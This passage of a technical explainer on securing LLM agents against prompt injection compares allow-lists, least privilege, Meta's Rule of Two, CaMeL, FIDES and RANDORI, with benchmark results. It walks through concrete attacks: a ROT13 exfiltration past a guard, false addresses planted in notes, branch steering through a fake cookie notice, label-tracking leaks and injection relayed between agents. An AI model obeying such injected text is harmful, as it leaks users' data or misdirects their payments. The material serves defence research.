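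The two zeros follow from the designs. With a list of approved destinations, ordinary code blocks any other address, whatever the model outputs. In the other design, the model that reads the page doesn't have the secret, and the planner doesn't read the page. This second design still produced a good summary in nine of ten runs without an attack.

A guard that searched outgoing data for the secret did worse. The researchers programmed it to decode several common encodings, and it caught the secret in all of them. But when the injection asked for ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, the secret got past the guard every time.

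The experiment was simpler than real use in that the agent never had a good reason to send the secret to anyone outside the trusted server, whereas an e-mail assistant has to send private documents to some people and not to others.

### Allow-lists, permissions and approval

An allow-list of destinations works best when the agent deals with a small, stable group, such as a payroll agent that pays existing employees. It is less suitable for a sales assistant that writes to new customers every day. It also can't prevent harm at an approved destination, and the Copilot attacks described earlier showed that an approved service may pass data on to someone else.

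Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling what it is authorised to do there. A normal mailbox login, for example, lets its holder read, send and delete messages. An agent that only summarises mail should have a read-only login.

Developers can also restrict an agent to a narrow set of tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper's designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This makes an agent less useful, but an injected instruction can't make it use a tool it doesn't have.

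Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test for deciding which capabilities to remove from an agent. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three capabilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally.

| Property removed | How the assistant would work |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It processes mail only from trusted senders |
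| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs in a test environment with no real mail |
| Outside communication and changes | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft |

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes such as deleting files, so the rule addresses damage as well as data theft. The first option can still fail, because a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's message. Meta also says the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of an injection, such as false information in the agent's answer.

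If a task needs all three properties, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check. Approval works only if people read what they approve. If an assistant requests approval 50 times a day and encounters one attack a month, its user will see about 1,500 harmless requests for every harmful one, and will probably stop reading them long before the attack. Meta lists approving requests without reading them among the ways a design that follows its rule can still fail.

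An approval screen should appear rarely and show the exact recipient, amount or file. Ordinary code should take these details from the tool call itself, because an injected instruction can change both the model's action and its description of that action.

### CaMeL on one task

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the split between planner and reader. The planner takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The reader processes that text and has no tools. The program stores the reader's output under a name, which the planner can use without receiving the output itself.

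In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere turned this idea into a working system called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system with an example from the researchers' paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

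The planner first writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. At this point no model has opened the notes. CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the program and attaches labels to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds of label, one for where a value came from and one for who may read it. For Bob's document, the plan and labels might look like this:

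| Step | Plan | Where the result came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the notes of the last meeting | Notes | People at the meeting |
| 2 | Have the reader extract Bob's address | Notes | People at the meeting |
| 3 | Have the reader extract the document's title | Notes | People at the meeting |
| 4 | Fetch the document with that title | Notes and company drive | People at the meeting who also have access to the document |
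| 5 | E-mail the document to the address | | |

An attacker might add a line to the notes telling the agent to forward the user's whole mailbox. The agent won't do so, because the line never reaches the planner and the plan has no step that forwards a mailbox.

A false address is more dangerous. If the attacker writes that Bob has a new address, the reader may extract it in step 2, and the plan will send the document there in step 5. The original split between planner and reader doesn't prevent this, because the attacker has changed a value without changing the plan.

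CaMeL's labels address this second attack. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the arguments and their labels and then allows or refuses the call. For example, an e-mail policy might allow an attachment to be sent only to someone who is permitted to read it.

| What the reader extracts | What happens at step 5 |
|---|---|
| Bob's real address, and he has access to the document | The program sends it |
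| The attacker's address | The policy blocks the call, or the program asks the user |
| Bob's real address, but he has no access to the document | The policy blocks the call, or the program asks the user |
| Bob's real address, with the title of a different document that he may read | The program sends the wrong document |

The third case is likely to be common, since people often ask for a document because they don't have access to it. The policy can't distinguish this honest request from the attack, so the user has to decide.

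Because the plan is fixed, additional environment queries do not expose the planner to more injected text, whether the agent reads one set of notes or 50. But each additional set gives the reader another chance to extract a false value.

### Completion rates and cost

CaMeL blocks attacks well, but it can prevent an agent from finishing ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL's released code, adapted to run on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, the lowest rate in the comparison, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). An agent using SecureClaw, a rival defence that keeps the step-by-step loop, completed 59.

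Part of CaMeL's loss in task completion comes from its security policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 of 48 with them on. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished.

The fixed plan itself reduces task completion, though the reduction seems to be smaller for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on 112 tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes code to process the results without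 seeing them.

CaMeL also uses more compute. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with an undefended GPT-4o agent.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

In the notation of the first section, a ReAct agent draws each action from P(· | c, hₜ), so its choice can depend on the history hₜ. CaMeL's planner draws the whole plan from P(· | c), before there is any history. This keeps injected text away from the planner, but it also removes the feedback that lets a ReAct agent adapt.

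Some tasks require that feedback. If a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the planner can't determine which tools the items require until it has read the list. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call such tasks data-dependent in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks this way, including 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks.

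Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that keeps the loop. The planner still chooses one action at a time and sees trusted results directly. When a tool returns untrusted text, the program stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Take a user who asks the agent to check three e-mails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting:

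1. The planner calls the tool that reads e-mail, and the program hides the messages in a variable.
2. The planner asks a separate reader whether there is a meeting request. The reader can answer only yes or no.
3. The planner looks at that answer.
4. If it is yes, the planner has the reader extract the details into another variable.
5. The planner creates the event using that variable.

An attacker can make the reader give the wrong answer in step 2, but a yes or no carries only one bit, too little to hold an instruction. The developer can let the reader pass on slightly more information by having it choose from a fixed list of jobs, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message.

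FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Data derived from two sources is untrusted if either source is, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two. One policy permits consequential actions only if untrusted text has not influenced them. Another permits the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it.

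The table shows results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Completion is the average over AgentDojo's four applications, and the attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

| Agent | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | Off | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary loop | On | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 0 |

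The policies stopped every attack even in the ordinary loop, but they halved its completion rate because a single untrusted message made the whole context untrusted. Hiding the message in a variable raised the rate by eight percentage points, and by 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

These results may slightly overstate how well FIDES works. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a real developer wouldn't know in advance where attacks will come from. The test also didn't include the restricted yes-or-no answers.

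CaMeL can also handle some data-dependent tasks by putting branches in the plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner has to prepare for windows, pop-ups and errors that it can't see, and its plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches. On the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in an ordinary loop, an agent with a fixed plan succeeded on 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

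A version built on FIDES performed about as well in a smaller test, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many. The FIDES version used more because it called the planner again with the full history at every step.

The three approaches differ mainly in how much the planner sees:

| | CaMeL | FIDES | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
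| When the agent chooses its actions | Before it reads anything | One at a time | One at a time, if the developer wishes |
| Untrusted text that reaches the planner | None | Short, restricted answers, or a full text if the planner opens it | All of it |
| What the developer has to write | Labels and a policy for each tool | Labels and a few general policies | Limits on each session |

### What the guarantees leave open

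CaMeL guarantees that the agent makes only tool calls the plan allows and that each call satisfies the policies, but the values in those calls can still be wrong. For example, a label can record that an address came from the meeting notes, but not whether the address is Bob's. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between information that influences a decision and information that justifies it.

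Garby and colleagues encountered this limit with RANDORI, an agent they designed as a more rigorous alternative to CaMeL. RANDORI tests its plan on invented data before running it for real, and it runs in a language whose handling of labels they proved correct. The planner can explicitly approve certain uses of untrusted data when it writes the plan. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on, although RANDORI enforced only some of those policies.

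Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on RANDORI succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent followed the user's instruction but paid the wrong payee. Without the planner's approval of untrusted data, the attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks.

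A fixed plan offers little protection if it allows almost anything. When a banking task required the agent to follow the instructions in a file, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file. Two attacks succeeded this way when the policies were turned off.

An attacker can also choose which branch of a legitimate plan the agent follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many of their plans included a step for dealing with cookie notices. When the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicked on it and opened a site of the attacker's choice. Cross-checks with the page's code and with a second model didn't reliably stop this attack without also interfering with ordinary tasks.

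Errors in the tracking can leave further gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. Suppose a plan sets "rich" to true, changes it to false if a secret bank balance is below a limit, and sends an e-mail if "rich" is still true. When the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so its label stays public and the e-mail reveals that the balance is high. An outsider can't insert such code into the plan, but the labels are also meant to protect against a planner's mistakes.

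The protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to read a database and one to send messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address as well. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the e-mail to its plan.

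Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the second planner never sees the data. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. These rates are averages over five models, each tested on 949 attack cases. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark's attacks are now too weak to measure how much the defence helps the strongest models.

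Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which Willison considers a serious burden for ordinary users. Stricter policies let fewer attacks through but produce more requests for approval. CaMeL also checks a policy only when it reaches the step the policy covers, so a task can fail late. For example, if a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL might check for that approval only after a long and expensive investigation.

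CaMeLoT checks such rules before the plan starts. It turns the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through them. If a path reaches the disconnection without an approval, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and revises the plan. The method handles loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as whether Bob may read a certain file, can only be checked when the plan runs.

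### Choosing measures for an e-mail assistant

For example, an assistant for someone at a small company might have five jobs and be able to read the user's mailbox, calendar and shared files. A single unrestricted agent doing all five would have all three of Meta's properties, so the developer gives each job its own session and permissions.

| Job | Limits | When the user has to approve | What an injection could still do |
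|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise new mail | Read-only access, and output as plain text without images or links | Never | Distort the summary |
| Add a meeting | A reader extracts the details, and code creates the event without guests | Only to invite other people | Add a false meeting |
| Answer a message | The model sees only that conversation, and code fixes the recipient | Before sending | Put a false statement in the draft |
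| Send a document | The planner fixes the steps first, and the recipient needs access to the document | If the recipient doesn't have access | Send the wrong document to someone who may read it |
| "Do what this e-mail asks" | The reader chooses one of the four jobs above | Before anything leaves the mailbox | Start the wrong job |

When an agent replies to a message, the recipient may be the attacker, so fixing the recipient doesn't prevent a leak. If the model has only the conversation with that sender, it can't reveal anything from the rest of the mailbox. When a reply needs a fact from elsewhere, such as the date of another meeting, the user can add it to the draft.

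The design for sending documents takes the most work to build of any in the table, and the developer may not need it. If the user sends two documents a week, an approval screen showing the address, the file name and the source of the address takes less work to build and is unlikely to cause fatigue. If the user sends 50 a day, labels and policies become worthwhile because they let the program send most documents without asking the user. The company then has to keep its file permissions accurate, since the policy relies on them.

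The last job is the closest to an ordinary ReAct agent, because its next step depends on what a stranger wrote. With only four jobs to choose from, the assistant will have to decline some reasonable requests, such as filling in a supplier's online form. The developer could add that as a fifth job, with its own limits, if users often need it.

The developer can test the design by replacing the model with a test program that returns the worst outputs the model could produce, such as an attacker's address, the title of a confidential file or a request for a tool that the job doesn't include. The surrounding code should refuse each one or ask the user. If it acts on one without asking, the design has a gap that a more resistant model would hide but not fix.
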